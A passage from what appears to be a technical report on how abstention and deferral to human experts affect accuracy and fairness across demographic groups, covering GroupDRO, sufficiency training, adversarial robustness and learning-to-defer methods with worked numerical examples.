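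These results are for confidence calculated from repeated answers. A model that states "I am 90% sure" may behave differently, but there is little evidence on this. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) warns of disparities in confidence by race, gender and age. Testoni and Calixto did not vary these characteristics or test models that reason at length before answering.

They also point out that the harm from a 7-point drop in accuracy depends on the clinic's workflow and on when a case goes to a human. Tests on stored questions can't show whether a doctor would notice the unsupported HIV diagnosis or accept it because the model seems sure. Members of patient groups told Riley and colleagues that they would generally want to know how uncertain their own prediction was, but only an experiment with people can show whether seeing the risk intervals would change their decisions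 or their doctors' decisions.

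## Tests on stored data: what abstention does to each group

Uncertainty estimates affect patients when a hospital uses them to let the model decide only the cases in which it is confident. To see how this affects each group, researchers can take stored cases with known outcomes, raise the confidence threshold step by step, and record each group's coverage and selective accuracy.

### Three patterns in five datasets

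Jones and colleagues, whose theorem links these results to the shape of a group's margins, took such measurements on five datasets. In each one, earlier work had found that models rely on a spurious correlation. The team formed a group for every combination of the true label and the misleading feature. For example, hair colour and gender give four groups: blond men, blond women, non-blond men and non-blond women. They trained standard image networks and the language model BERT to minimize the average error, without giving them the group labels.

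| Dataset and task | Misleading feature | Group that usually did worst | Its accuracy as the model abstained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: does a celebrity have blond hair? | Gender | Blond men (0.9% of training data) | Fell |
| Waterbirds: water bird or land bird? | Background | Water birds on land (1.2%) | Rose at some thresholds, fell at others |
| CheXpert-device: is there fluid around the lung? | Support device, such as a chest tube | Patients with fluid but no device (4.9%) | Rose at some thresholds, fell at others |
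| CivilComments: is an online comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Toxic comments that mention it (0.9%) | Rose at some thresholds, fell at others |
| MultiNLI: does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | Words such as "never" | "Neither" pairs with such a word | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, so a developer who checked only the average would have seen no problem. On CelebA, the network classified fewer than half of the blond men correctly before any abstention, and the more confident it was about one of them, the more likely it was to be wrong.

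On MultiNLI, abstention helped every group but widened the accuracy gap. When the model decided half the cases instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst group. This cut the worst group's error rate by 29% and the next-worst group's by 78%.

The results were similar when Jones and colleagues measured confidence with Monte Carlo dropout, though slightly worse on some datasets. At very low coverage the estimates are noisy, because few predictions remain. All five datasets contain a known spurious correlation, so the results show that abstention can harm a group but not how often it does.

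### Missed fluid on chest X-rays

The chest X-ray dataset is the closest of the five to a human-critical setting. Doctors often treat a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) by inserting a chest tube. The tube is visible on later X-rays, so a network can learn to detect tubes instead of fluid. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube. A correct prediction would be most useful for these patients, because doctors may not have diagnosed or treated them yet.

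A confidence threshold offers these patients little protection. When the network finds no tube, it may predict no fluid with high confidence, and the system then keeps the prediction instead of passing the X-ray to a doctor. Suppose 100 patients have fluid but no tube, and the network detects the fluid in 60 of them. If it abstains on 40 of the 60 correct predictions and 15 of the 40 wrong ones, 20 correct and 25 wrong predictions remain, so accuracy in this group falls from 60% to 44%.

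The same numbers show that selective accuracy is a limited measure of harm. The network missed 40 patients before it could abstain and misses 25 now. If the doctor finds the fluid in all 55 patients the network abstained on, abstention has helped 15 patients, even though selective accuracy is lower. If the doctor overlooks it in more than 15 of them, the group is worse off. Jones and colleagues leave the drawbacks of abstention to future work.

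They also made the correlation stronger than it is in the original collection of X-rays by selecting training images so that the presence of fluid matched the presence of a device in 90% of them. A hospital's own data might contain a weaker correlation and cause fewer confident misses.

### Why each result needs a reference

Abstention can favour one group even when the accuracy gap narrows, so each result needs a standard to compare it against. For example, without abstention, the skin-lesion classifier from the start of the report is right on 720 of 800 lighter-skin lesions and 156 of 200 darker-skin ones. With the hospital's threshold, it keeps 761 of its 876 right predictions and 59 of its 124 wrong ones.

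One yardstick is the group-agnostic reference from the section on margins, which keeps the same totals but ignores group. Each group therefore keeps the same fraction of its right predictions and the same fraction of its wrong ones. For darker skin, the expected accuracy is

(156 × 761/876) / (156 × 761/876 + 44 × 59/124) = 86.6%

The "Robin Hood" reference also keeps 761 right and 59 wrong predictions, but chooses them to make the groups' accuracies as equal as possible. It can keep all 156 right predictions on darker skin and only 12 of the 44 wrong ones.

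| | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 90.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 points |
| Hospital's threshold | 95.0% | 80.0% | 15.0 points |
| Group-agnostic reference | 94.3% | 86.6% | 7.7 points |
| Robin Hood reference | 92.8% | 92.9% | About 0 points |

Even a choice that ignored group would have narrowed the gap to 7.7 points, so the hospital's threshold favoured lighter-skinned patients. The Robin Hood reference is the best result possible with the same totals.

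On the worst group in each of the five datasets, the real models did substantially worse than the group-agnostic reference, which itself was far behind the Robin Hood reference. Jones and colleagues proved a condition that helps to explain this. Suppose every group's accuracy is above 50%. To match the group-agnostic reference at all thresholds, a model must satisfy

(density of borderline cases in other groups) / (density in worst group) ≤ (error rate of other groups) / (error rate of worst group)

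where a borderline case has a margin close to zero. In the hospital's example the error rates are 10% and 22%, so borderline cases would have to be at least 2.2 times as common among darker-skin lesions as among lighter-skin ones. The larger the initial accuracy gap, the harder this is to achieve. This suggests that developers should reduce the gap before they add abstention.

### Training for the worst group

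GroupDRO, which the last section introduced, does this by minimizing the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimize over θ: max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

Suppose the average loss on chest X-rays is 1.0 for patients with fluid but no device, who make up 4.9% of the training images, and 0.2 for everyone else. The overall average is then 0.24. Now suppose a change to the network would lower the first loss to 0.5 and raise the second to 0.25. Ordinary training would not make this change, because the overall average would rise to 0.26, but GroupDRO would, because the largest group loss would fall from 1.0 to 0.5.

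When Jones and colleagues trained with GroupDRO, the groups' accuracies were much more similar before any abstention, and the worst group's accuracy rose as the model abstained more. It rose about as fast as in the group-agnostic reference, though it fell slightly short on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. GroupDRO targets only the groups' losses, but it also made their margin distributions more similar, and those distributions determine the effect of abstention.

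The main drawback of GroupDRO is that somebody must record the group of every training case. For the X-rays, this means recording whether each of 112,100 images shows the fluid and the device. GroupDRO also can't target a group that nobody has thought to record. If the misleading feature were a hospital's scanner instead of a chest tube, labels for chest tubes might not help.

Wrong labels can also make the results hard to interpret. On MultiNLI, two groups' accuracies still fell when overall coverage dropped to about 20%. Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 most confident examples from these groups and found that 17 had the wrong label. The model may therefore have been right on many of the confident predictions that were counted as errors.

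### Giving a score the same meaning in every group

Bu and colleagues instead train for sufficiency, which, as the section on margins explained, can keep abstention from lowering any group's accuracy. In training, they do the following:

1. A shared network turns each case into a set of features.
2. A small classifier for each group learns to predict the label from those features.
3. For every training case, they compare the prediction of its own group's classifier with that of a randomly drawn group's classifier.
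4. They adjust the shared network to predict well while shrinking the advantage of the case's own classifier.

If the advantage disappears, the group no longer adds information about the label. A single joint classifier makes the final predictions, so the model needs group labels only during training.

The table gives average selective accuracy over all coverages, followed by the average gap in precision between the two groups. Lower gaps are better.

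| Dataset | Ordinary training | GroupDRO | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 93.1% / 22.0 points | 91.1% / 11.6 points | 88.7% / 2.1 points |
| CelebA | 85.2% / 9.4 points | 96.5% / 1.8 points | 97.5% / 1.3 points |
| CivilComments | 88.8% / 2.6 points | 94.4% / 1.3 points | 94.3% / 1.0 points |
| CheXpert-device | 92.9% / 6.4 points | 93.3% / 8.0 points | 93.4% / 3.1 points |

Sufficiency gave the smallest gap on every dataset. It lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on the census records, but Bu and colleagues had created an extreme imbalance there by removing all but 50 of the high earners of one sex. Accuracy rose on the other datasets, which is surprising because ordinary training aims at average accuracy. The ordinary models may have been poorly tuned. The differences of a point or less could also be chance, since the table has no margins of error.

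These results do not resolve the problem of patients whose fluid the model misses. Precision counts only positive predictions, so these patients do not affect it. Bu and colleagues compare all patients who have a support device with all who do not, and their worst case is patients with a device but no fluid, who receive false alarms. Jones and colleagues' worst group contains only patients with fluid, and calibration within the broader group without a device does not guarantee better accuracy for them. A hospital worried about missed fluid would have to measure it directly.

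### Changing which predictions the model withholds

Developers can also change the abstention rule without changing the classifier. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, warn that abstention widens the differences between groups when it reduces errors only for the majority. Their rule therefore flags predictions that seem unfair as well as uncertain ones.

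The system first searches for groups whose predictions depend on race or sex. For example, if the classifier predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree and 40% of other people with that degree, Black people with a master's degree count as an at-risk group. For each person in such a group, the system finds the most similar people inside and outside a favoured reference group, such as white men. If those inside the reference group had good outcomes much more often than those outside it, the system flags the person's prediction as unfair.

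The system sends a confident but unfair prediction to a human, together with the reason for the flag, and does the same with a fair but uncertain one. If a prediction is both unfair and uncertain, the system reverses it. Lenders and colleagues reason that such predictions are probably wrong anyway, but the reversal means that some of the most doubtful cases never reach a human. The rule also requires each person's race and sex at the time of the decision, and someone has to choose the reference group. If the human can take only a fixed number of cases, every case passed on for unfairness leaves less room for uncertain ones.

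*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) drops the confidence threshold. Its method groups people with the same recorded characteristics into cells and gives everyone in a cell the same prediction. It abstains only if the data rule out both possible predictions for the cell.

Suppose 3 of the 6 people in a cell reoffended. Starting from a uniform prior, which treats all reoffending rates as equally likely, the chance that the next person does not reoffend is (3 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 4/8. If that person does not, the chance for the one after is 5/9, and so on. The chance that six new people all stay out of trouble is therefore

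4/8 × 5/9 × 6/10 × 7/11 × 8/12 × 9/13 ≈ 0.049

This probability is too high to rule out "no" as the prediction for the whole cell, and by symmetry "yes" is possible too. The method then chooses the answer that best fits the larger, overlapping groups these people belong to, such as all men of the same age. If instead 51 of 100 people reoffended, the chance that none of 100 new people would reoffend is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, and the chance that all of them would is also tiny. The data rule out both answers, so the method abstains.

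In the terms used earlier, it abstains on aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty. One of its cells in the COMPAS data contains 126 non-white men aged 25 to 45 with a misdemeanour battery charge, one to five earlier offences and no juvenile record. Of these men, 45% reoffended, but a decision tree, a neural network and a model adjusted for fairness all predicted that none would.

The share of people on whom the method abstained varied widely, from 9.6% in the COMPAS data and 11.3% in a bank marketing dataset to 50.4% in the Adult Income data. O'Neill and Costello take the last figure as a sign that the recorded variables are too crude for reliable predictions.

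The rule is meant partly to protect minorities, because a confidence threshold abstains most often on small groups. But it may reverse the imbalance. Only large cells can rule out both answers, and in the Adult data 75% of white people are in cells of at least 100, compared with 25% of non-white people. The method therefore probably passes white people to a human more often, and more often gives non-white people an automated decision based on a handful of similar cases.

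Its accuracy on new people is also uncertain. On the COMPAS cases it decided, it was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the best of the other models. But O'Neill and Costello tested it on the same records it had used to derive its predictions. The 5,388 defendants fall into 1,485 cells, an average of fewer than four people per cell. When a cell contains only one person, the method can often be right by repeating that person's recorded outcome. O'Neill and Costello argue that wide uncertainty for small cells prevents ordinary overfitting, and leave a test on unseen records to future work. The method also needs categories instead of continuous measurements, so it would not work on X-rays.

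### Similar abstention rates for girls and boys

Abstention sometimes falls evenly across groups. Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Defer*, used data from Eedi, an online learning platform, to test three models that predict whether a pupil will answer the next maths question correctly. Each model made 149,278 predictions for 1,493 pupils who were not in the training data, and abstained on the 20% whose Monte Carlo dropout predictions varied most. Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points, from about 72%.

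| Pupils | Abstention rate across groups and models |
|---|---|
| Female, male and unspecified gender | 19–22% |
| Four levels of ability | 16–23% |
| School years 5 to 8 | 15–18% |
| School years 9 to 11 | 22–29% |

One likely reason for the similar rates by gender is that the models receive only questions and earlier answers, which contain no misleading cue like the water behind a bird or the tube in a chest. Sargeant and colleagues expect abstention to widen gaps when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, but girls and boys are presumably both common in the training data.

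School year is different because older pupils answer different questions. Mitton and colleagues think the models abstain more on older pupils because those pupils get harder questions. But the models' predictions had lower entropy on harder questions, where the models could confidently predict failure. The explanation could still be right, since the abstention rule used the variance of the predictions and not their entropy, but it needs a direct test.

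The results also depend on how researchers form the groups. Mitton and colleagues compare all girls with all boys, whereas Jones and colleagues split each gender by the true label. Blond men make up only 0.9% of the CelebA training photographs, so a comparison of all men with all women could easily have hidden the confident errors on them. In Mitton and colleagues' study, the equivalent group would be weak pupils who answer correctly. The models abstained least on the weakest quarter of pupils, at 16% to 17%. Mitton and colleagues welcome this because the models do not pass weak pupils to a teacher by default. But it could also mean that the models confidently expect these pupils to fail, and that no teacher checks the prediction for a pupil who has just understood a topic. Mitton and colleagues call for more study of confident predictions of failure.

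Equal abstention rates do not guarantee equal accuracy either. Suppose a model would be right on 720 of 1,000 answers from each gender, but abstains on 200 in each group. If 40 of the abstentions for girls and 100 of those for boys prevent an error, selective accuracy (accuracy on the remaining 800 answers) is 70% for girls and 77.5% for boys. Mitton and colleagues report abstention rates by gender but not accuracy, so their model's selective accuracy could differ in this way.

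Their rates also apply to only one threshold. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that coverage is equal across groups at every threshold if and only if the confidence score is independent of group. Overall coverage is a weighted average of the groups' coverages, so it equals the lowest only if every group has the same coverage. If that is true at every threshold, the scores must have the same distribution in every group. Equal coverage at one threshold is a much weaker condition, so a school that wanted its models to abstain on 40% of answers would have to check each group's coverage again at the new threshold.

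The choice of confidence score can change the coverage gap even when the model stays the same. *The Margin Knows the Background* compares two scores for three models that match images with text. On Waterbirds, using the largest raw output as the score gave a smaller gap than the other score for all three models, but on NICO++ neither score was consistently better. Rabanser and Papernot warn that institutions could deliberately abstain on people they would rather not serve. Publishing coverage by group would help to expose this.

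### When someone alters the inputs

All these tests used unaltered inputs. Abstention can catch the extra errors caused by an attack only if the wrong predictions still have higher uncertainty than the right ones. Kalita and Singh's experiments showed that attacked images can receive higher confidence than clean ones.

Adversarial training does not reliably solve this problem. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared six existing versions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one setting, networks trained with three strong methods could decide only 18%, 23% and 26% of attacked images while keeping their error rate at 5%.

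Their main measure is the share of all images that a network both decides and gets wrong, averaged over all coverages. It combines accuracy and ranking. If e is the error rate and a is the AUROC, the probability that a random right prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one, then

average share = e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − a)

The first term would remain even if every error ranked below every correct prediction, while the second grows as the ranking gets worse. Solving for *a* separates the two effects in the published averages, which are for attacked images, with the simplest of four ways of varying the training images.

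| Training | Accuracy | Average share decided wrongly | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.6% | 12.3% | 0.98 |
| TRADES | 52.9% | 12.8% | 0.93 |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 11.3% | 0.93 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 55.4% | 10.7% | 0.97 |

TRADES and IKL-AT are later versions of adversarial training that also keep predictions for clean and attacked images close together. IKL-AT was 4.6 points more accurate than standard adversarial training but ranked its errors less well, which a developer who looked only at accuracy under attack would not notice. The ranking was still far better than chance, so much of the difficulty with abstention under attack comes from the number of errors. When 44% of predictions are wrong, even a fairly good ranking leaves many errors among the cases the network decides.

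Evidential adversarial training, the new method of Sournac and colleagues, protects the ranking by limiting how much an attack can change the network's confidence. For each class c, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence. Adding 1 to this amount gives α_c, and the probability of class c is α_c divided by the sum of the α values over all classes. The system abstains if the entropy of these probabilities is too high.

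At each training step, the method searches for the small change to an image that moves the values of log α_c the most. It then adjusts the network to classify the clean image correctly and reduce this movement. Suppose the skin-lesion classifier gives a lesion a 60% probability of being malignant, and no attack can move either logarithm by more than 0.1. The log-odds can then change by at most 0.2, so the probability stays between 55% and 65%. If the hospital requires 80% confidence, the lesion still goes to a doctor. Training makes this stability more likely but does not guarantee it for a new image.

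Over the four ways of varying the training images, the method averaged 71.8% accuracy on clean and attacked images, compared with 70.3% for the existing method with the best overall trade-off. The average share decided wrongly fell from 7.7% to 6.5%. The table shows that the gain over IKL-AT comes from ranking errors better, since the new method is slightly less accurate under attack. Its gain over standard adversarial training comes from higher accuracy, as the two rank errors about equally well.

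Part of the gain depends on an older technique that also disturbs the network's weights during training. In one setting, removing this technique lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 68.5% and raised the share of cases decided wrongly from 6.7% to 8.2%, close to the results of existing methods. Removing the penalty on movement lowered accuracy much further, to 20.1%.

Sournac and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, which have no demographic groups. No published test of abstention under attack seems to report results for groups of people. Overall figures could hide a large difference between groups. Groups A and B from the section on margins have mean margins of 2 and 0.5. With a threshold of 1 and B making up 10% of patients, an attack that lowers every margin by 0.5 would reduce overall selective accuracy only from 99.0% to 96.7%, but would reduce group B's from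 82% to 50%.

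## Simulations of deferral to human experts

Selective accuracy covers only the cases a model decides itself, but in a hospital someone also has to decide the rest. Researchers can estimate how each group would fare by combining the model with a simulated human, usually a program that gives the correct answer at a chosen rate, which can differ between groups.

### When the model should defer

Deferring the cases about which a model is least certain may not improve decisions, because the human may do no better on them. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) imagine a model that is bad at recognizing melanomas without pigment and therefore defers them. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, patients are better off with the model's uncertain prediction.

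Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved which rule gives the fewest errors. The system should defer a case with features x whenever

P(human is right | x) ≥ maxᵧ P(y | x)

The right side is the probability that the best possible classifier is correct. A human can beat this classifier by using information that is not in x, for example by feeling the lesion or asking how fast it has grown. Chow's rule is the special case in which the human's expected loss is the same for every patient.

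Suppose a hospital has two equally large groups of patients, and its doctors have time for half of all cases. The model is right for 90% of group A and 70% of group B, and the doctors are right for 95% of group A and 65% of group B. For simplicity, these rates apply to every case in a group, and the model's confidence matches its rates.

| Rule | Group A | Group B | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
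| No deferral | 90% | 70% | 80% | 20 points |
| Defer the least certain half | 90% | 65% | 77.5% | 25 points |
| Defer where the doctor is more likely to be right | 95% | 70% | 82.5% | 25 points |

Deferring by uncertainty sends all of group B to the doctors, who do worse than the model on that group. Deferring by comparison instead sends them group A, on which they do better than the model. Both rules widen the gap between the groups by 5 points, but only deferring by comparison raises average performance.

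No choice of cases to defer could narrow the gap here, because the gap is 20 + 5a + 5b points when the doctors decide a share a of group A and a share b of group B. A hospital that wanted the smallest gap would defer no cases, which would deny group A a gain of 5 points without helping group B. Deferral can narrow the gap if the doctors improve on the model more in group B than in group A. If they were right for 80% of group B, the comparison rule would send them group B instead of group A, and the gap would fall to 10 points.

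The rule extends to several experts who charge for their time. According to *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the best choice is whoever has the lowest expected cost, counting errors and fees. If an error costs 1, a specialist who is right 95% of the time and charges 0.10 has an expected cost of 0.15. A general practitioner who is right 90% of the time and charges 0.02 has an expected cost of 0.12, and should get the case unless the model's risk of error is below 0.12.

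### Training the rule on a human's decisions

In practice nobody knows these probabilities, so developers train the deferral rule on past cases for which they have both the true label and the human's decision. Madras and colleagues minimize

Σᵢ [(1 − sᵢ) · (model's loss on case i) + sᵢ · (human's loss on case i)]

where sᵢ is 1 if the system defers case i and 0 if it does not. They add a fairness term, multiplied by a weight that the developer chooses. The term is the average of two gaps between groups, one in false positive rates and one in false negative rates. If these gaps are 6 and 10 points, the term is 0.08. It counts the final decisions of the whole system, so the system can offset a human's bias by deferring fewer cases from the group that the human treats badly.

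Madras and colleagues had no suitable records of real decisions, so they trained a second network to stand in for the human and gave it one fact that the model lacked. On the COMPAS data, this was whether the defendant went on to commit a violent offence. On insurance records, used to predict whether patients had other serious illnesses, it was the patient's main condition. The simulated human had an error rate of 24% on COMPAS and 16% on the insurance records, compared with 29% and 21% for the model.

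They also made two worse versions of this human. They trained one to have very unequal error rates between groups. For the other, they reversed 30% of the decisions about younger defendants or, in the health records, about men.

The systems that learned from the human's decisions did better than those that ignored them. With the biased human, they usually deferred fewer than 20% of the COMPAS cases, and they deferred Black defendants at a different rate from other defendants. With the inconsistent human, they deferred fewer of the cases that this human often got wrong. The best combination of model and human was more accurate than either alone, even though this human was less accurate overall than the model. The most accurate systems also had the highest accuracy on their worst group, out of four groups formed by race and age on COMPAS and by age and sex on the health records.

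However, the COMPAS result provides little evidence about real judges, because the extra fact is part of the outcome that the judge is supposed to predict, so nobody could know it when making the decision. The health records are a more realistic test, because a doctor may well know a patient's main condition.

### Treating deferral as one more answer

The number of errors is hard to minimize directly. A tiny change to a network's parameters usually leaves it the same, so it gives no indication of which way to adjust them. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth surrogate loss that treats "defer" as one more class. For a case with true label y, the loss is

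L = −log p(y) − h · log p(defer)

where h is 1 if the human was right about that case and 0 otherwise. The probabilities p come from a softmax over all the labels and "defer".

If the human was wrong, only the first term remains, and training raises the probability of the true label at the expense of everything else, including "defer". If the human was right, the true label and "defer" are both acceptable answers, and training raises the probability of both. Over many similar cases, the loss is lowest when each probability is proportional to how often that answer is acceptable. Suppose 70% of lesions with a certain appearance are malignant and 30% benign, and the doctor is right about 80% of them. The three frequencies add up to 1.8, so the ideal outputs are 0.7/1.8 = 0.39 for "malignant", 0.17 for "benign" and 0.44 for "defer". The system defers, which matches the optimal rule. If the doctor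 were right about only 60%, the outputs would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the system would predict "malignant".

This result assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any rule. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), later work showed that the guarantee fails for restricted types of model. Minimizing the loss can then miss a combination of model and human that makes no errors.

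Training the classifier and the deferral rule together allows a simple model to specialize. Mozannar and Sontag simulated two groups and a human who predicted one of them as accurately as possible. A linear classifier trained on both groups has to compromise between them, but a jointly trained one can focus on the group that the human predicts badly. Over 200 simulated datasets, the joint system was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than a system that trained the classifier first and then compared its confidence with the human's estimated accuracy. To get this gain, they had to drop the first term of the loss whenever the human was right. The classifier then learns nothing from those cases, so a hospital could not rely on it when the doctor is away.

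Deferring to a human can make a system less fair even when the human is fair. In another simulation, Mozannar and Sontag used 24,783 tweets that annotators had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. A language model estimated which tweets were in African-American English. A false positive is a harmless tweet that the system flags, and the table shows the gap in false positive rates between these tweets and the others. The classifier alone had a gap of 23 percentage points.

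| Accuracy of simulated human: African-American English / other tweets | Human alone | Surrogate loss | Comparing confidence | Rule that knows the human's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 90% | 3 points | 29 points | 45 points | 32 points |
| 75% / 90% | 7 points | 37 points | 41 points | 45 points |
| 90% / 75% | 8 points | 23 points | 15 points | 15 points |

With the equally accurate human, all three rules raised overall accuracy from 88% to at least 93% but widened the gap. The classifier may have been too confident about its mistakes on African-American English. Suppose it wrongly flags 50 of 100 harmless tweets in African-American English and 30 of 100 others. If it defers 5 of the first 50 mistakes and 25 of the other 30 to a human who corrects them all, 45 and 5 mistakes remain, and the gap doubles from 20 to 40 points. Two of the rules narrowed the gap when the human was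 less accurate on the other tweets, presumably because this bias partly offset the classifier's.

### Estimating whether the human is right

A hospital whose doctors have little time must also rank cases by how much a doctor would add. This requires a reliable estimate of q, the probability that the doctor is right. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) showed that the surrogate loss does not reliably provide this estimate. At the ideal solution, p(defer) is q/(1 + q), so q equals p(defer)/(1 − p(defer)). But training does not keep p(defer) at or below one half. If it is 0.6, the estimate of q is 1.5, which is impossible for a probability. In a simulation on CIFAR-10, the estimate exceeded 1 for 39.4% of the test images.

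The alternative trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label and another for whether the human is right, so the estimate of q always lies between 0 and 1. Like the surrogate loss, its loss leads to the optimal rule in theory. Its calibration error was 3.0%, compared with 7.6% for the surrogate loss with estimates above 1 rounded down to 1. But this error is measured over all images together, so the estimate can still be too high for a group on which the doctor is less accurate.

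### Several experts with different biases

Most hospitals have several doctors, who may have different biases. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) treats the classifier as one member of a panel. For each case, a second network gives every member a weight, and the system predicts the positive class if the members who vote for it have a total weight of more than one half. The balanced version of the method counts each group's average loss equally, whatever the group's size. The minimax version minimizes the highest group loss, as GroupDRO does. Neither version requires the group of a new case as input.

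The panel was tested on the tweets with 20 simulated experts. Fifteen were less accurate on tweets in African-American English, and five were less accurate on the other tweets. For the same study, 170 crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, judged 1,471 tweets. The table shows accuracy on the other tweets first, then on tweets in African-American English.

| System | With simulated experts | With crowdworkers |
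|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 86% / 96% | 76% / 80% |
| Panel | 89% / 97% | 87% / 83% |
| Balanced panel | 92% / 98% | 87% / 81% |
| Minimax panel | 98% / 97% | 87% / 83% |

With simulated experts, the minimax panel nearly closed the gap and was also the most accurate overall, at 98% compared with 92% for the ordinary panel. This is surprising, since the ordinary panel is trained for average accuracy, and may mean that its training did not reach the best weights.

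The fair versions brought no clear benefit with crowdworkers. Their individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 98%. Of the 170 crowdworkers, 75 were more accurate on tweets in African-American English and 92 on other tweets, so the system had differences to exploit. But each person had judged only 50 to 100 tweets, which may be too few to learn their strengths. A majority vote of the roughly ten people who judged each tweet was about 87% accurate, slightly better than the panel's 85%. The learned weights therefore showed no advantage over asking everybody, although the panel might save work if it could rely on fewer people.

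Collecting more judgements is expensive. According to *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), theoretical work on deferral generally assumes that developers can collect them with no spending limit. A hospital would have to ask each of its doctors to diagnose many stored images. Mozannar and Sontag tried a cheaper approach, in which a model uses a small sample of a person's judgements to learn where that person errs, then fills in the rest.

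### Fairness, deferral and workload on medical images

Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, combine group fairness, deferral and a limit on clinicians' workload in a system called PecMan. They train it in three steps:

1. A shared network learns to extract features from the images. Difficult images get more weight, and so do groups whose losses differ most from the rest.
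2. Each group gets its own final layer, trained only on that group's images.
3. A gate learns to choose one or more of the group models, a clinician, or both for each image, and another network merges their answers. A constraint sets the minimum share of the work that the AI models must do.

PecMan requires each patient's group during training but not afterwards. When the AI models and clinicians each handled about half of the skin-lesion images, about 70% of the images assigned to an AI model went to the one for the patient's own sex. The final answer can differ from that of a selected clinician. In one published example, the gate selected a clinician who answered "malignant" and a model that answered "benign", and the final answer was "benign", which was correct.

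The tests used four public collections of images and simulated clinicians.

| Images | Groups | Accuracy of simulated clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| HAM10000: 9,948 skin lesions | Men, women | 98% |
| CMMD: 5,152 mammograms | Up to 55 years, over 55 | 92%, 98% |
| CheXpert: 222,793 chest X-rays | Men, women | 95% |
| MIMIC-CXR: 370,955 chest X-rays | White, non-white | 95% |

Zhang and colleagues averaged the whole system's AUROC across all levels of coverage. They did the same with an equity-scaled AUROC, which is lower when the groups' results differ. The table shows both averages in percent for three of the collections. FairDi is a group-fairness method that does not use deferral, and DCE defers but does not address group fairness. Fair L2D adapts the approach of Madras and colleagues, and LECODU can defer to a clinician or combine the clinician's answer with a model's.

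| Method | HAM10000 | CMMD | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.3 / 90.5 | 88.3 / 84.2 | 90.5 / 90.3 |
| FairDi | 95.9 / 95.6 | 91.0 / 87.6 | 91.4 / 91.0 |
| DCE | 91.6 / 90.6 | 86.2 / 82.5 | 90.7 / 90.6 |
| Fair L2D | 94.0 / 93.6 | 92.0 / 88.6 | 91.0 / 90.8 |
| LECODU | 94.6 / 94.4 | 92.1 / 88.6 | 91.2 / 91.0 |
| PecMan | 97.6 / 97.2 | 92.9 / 89.7 | 93.0 / 92.2 |

PecMan had the highest scores throughout. On CheXpert, its equity-scaled score was 93.5, compared with 92.1 for LECODU, the next best. However, a method can have a higher equity-scaled score and still have a larger gap between groups. The difference between the two numbers in a cell is how much the score falls because of differences between groups. On MIMIC-CXR, this is 0.8 points for PecMan and 0.2 for ordinary training, which suggests that PecMan had a larger racial gap and that its better equity-scaled score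 came from higher overall accuracy.

The comparison with the fairness methods also favours PecMan. These methods have no deferral rule, so Zhang and colleagues calculated their averages from only two points, the model alone and the clinician alone. This is roughly equivalent to deferring cases at random. PecMan can add its AI models' answers even when a clinician sees every case. Zhang and colleagues also ran a fairer test, on HAM10000 only, in which they gave FairDi a deferral rule, and PecMan still did better.

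A larger problem is that the simulated clinicians make errors at random, regardless of how hard the image is. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images and a clinician on 50. If the clinician's errors are random, the clinician will correctly read about 95 of the 100 images that the model gets wrong. If 40 of the clinician's 50 errors fall on those 100 images because the images are hard for everyone, the clinician will correctly read only 60 of them. Random errors can therefore make deferral look more useful than it would be in a clinic. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out such patterns and clinicians' biases. Only the mammogram test used clinicians whose accuracy differed between groups.

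They also present a proof that choosing the decision-maker case by case reduces gaps between groups, but it only shows that the gap is at most the difference in error rates when every case goes to the best decision-maker, plus an allowance for misdirected cases. In the example with groups A and B, perfect choices lead to error rates of 5% and 30%, so the limit is 25 points, although the gap without deferral is only 20.

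### Protecting the deferral rule against altered inputs

A small change to an input can mislead a deferral rule into sending the case to the wrong decision-maker. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, developed a defence called SARD for systems in which the model and the experts are already in place and only the deferral rule needs training. The rule gives each decision-maker j a score and picks the highest. For each training case, SARD minimizes

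Σⱼ τⱼ · [Φⱼ(x) + ν · max over x′ of ‖Δⱼ(x′) − Δⱼ(x)‖]

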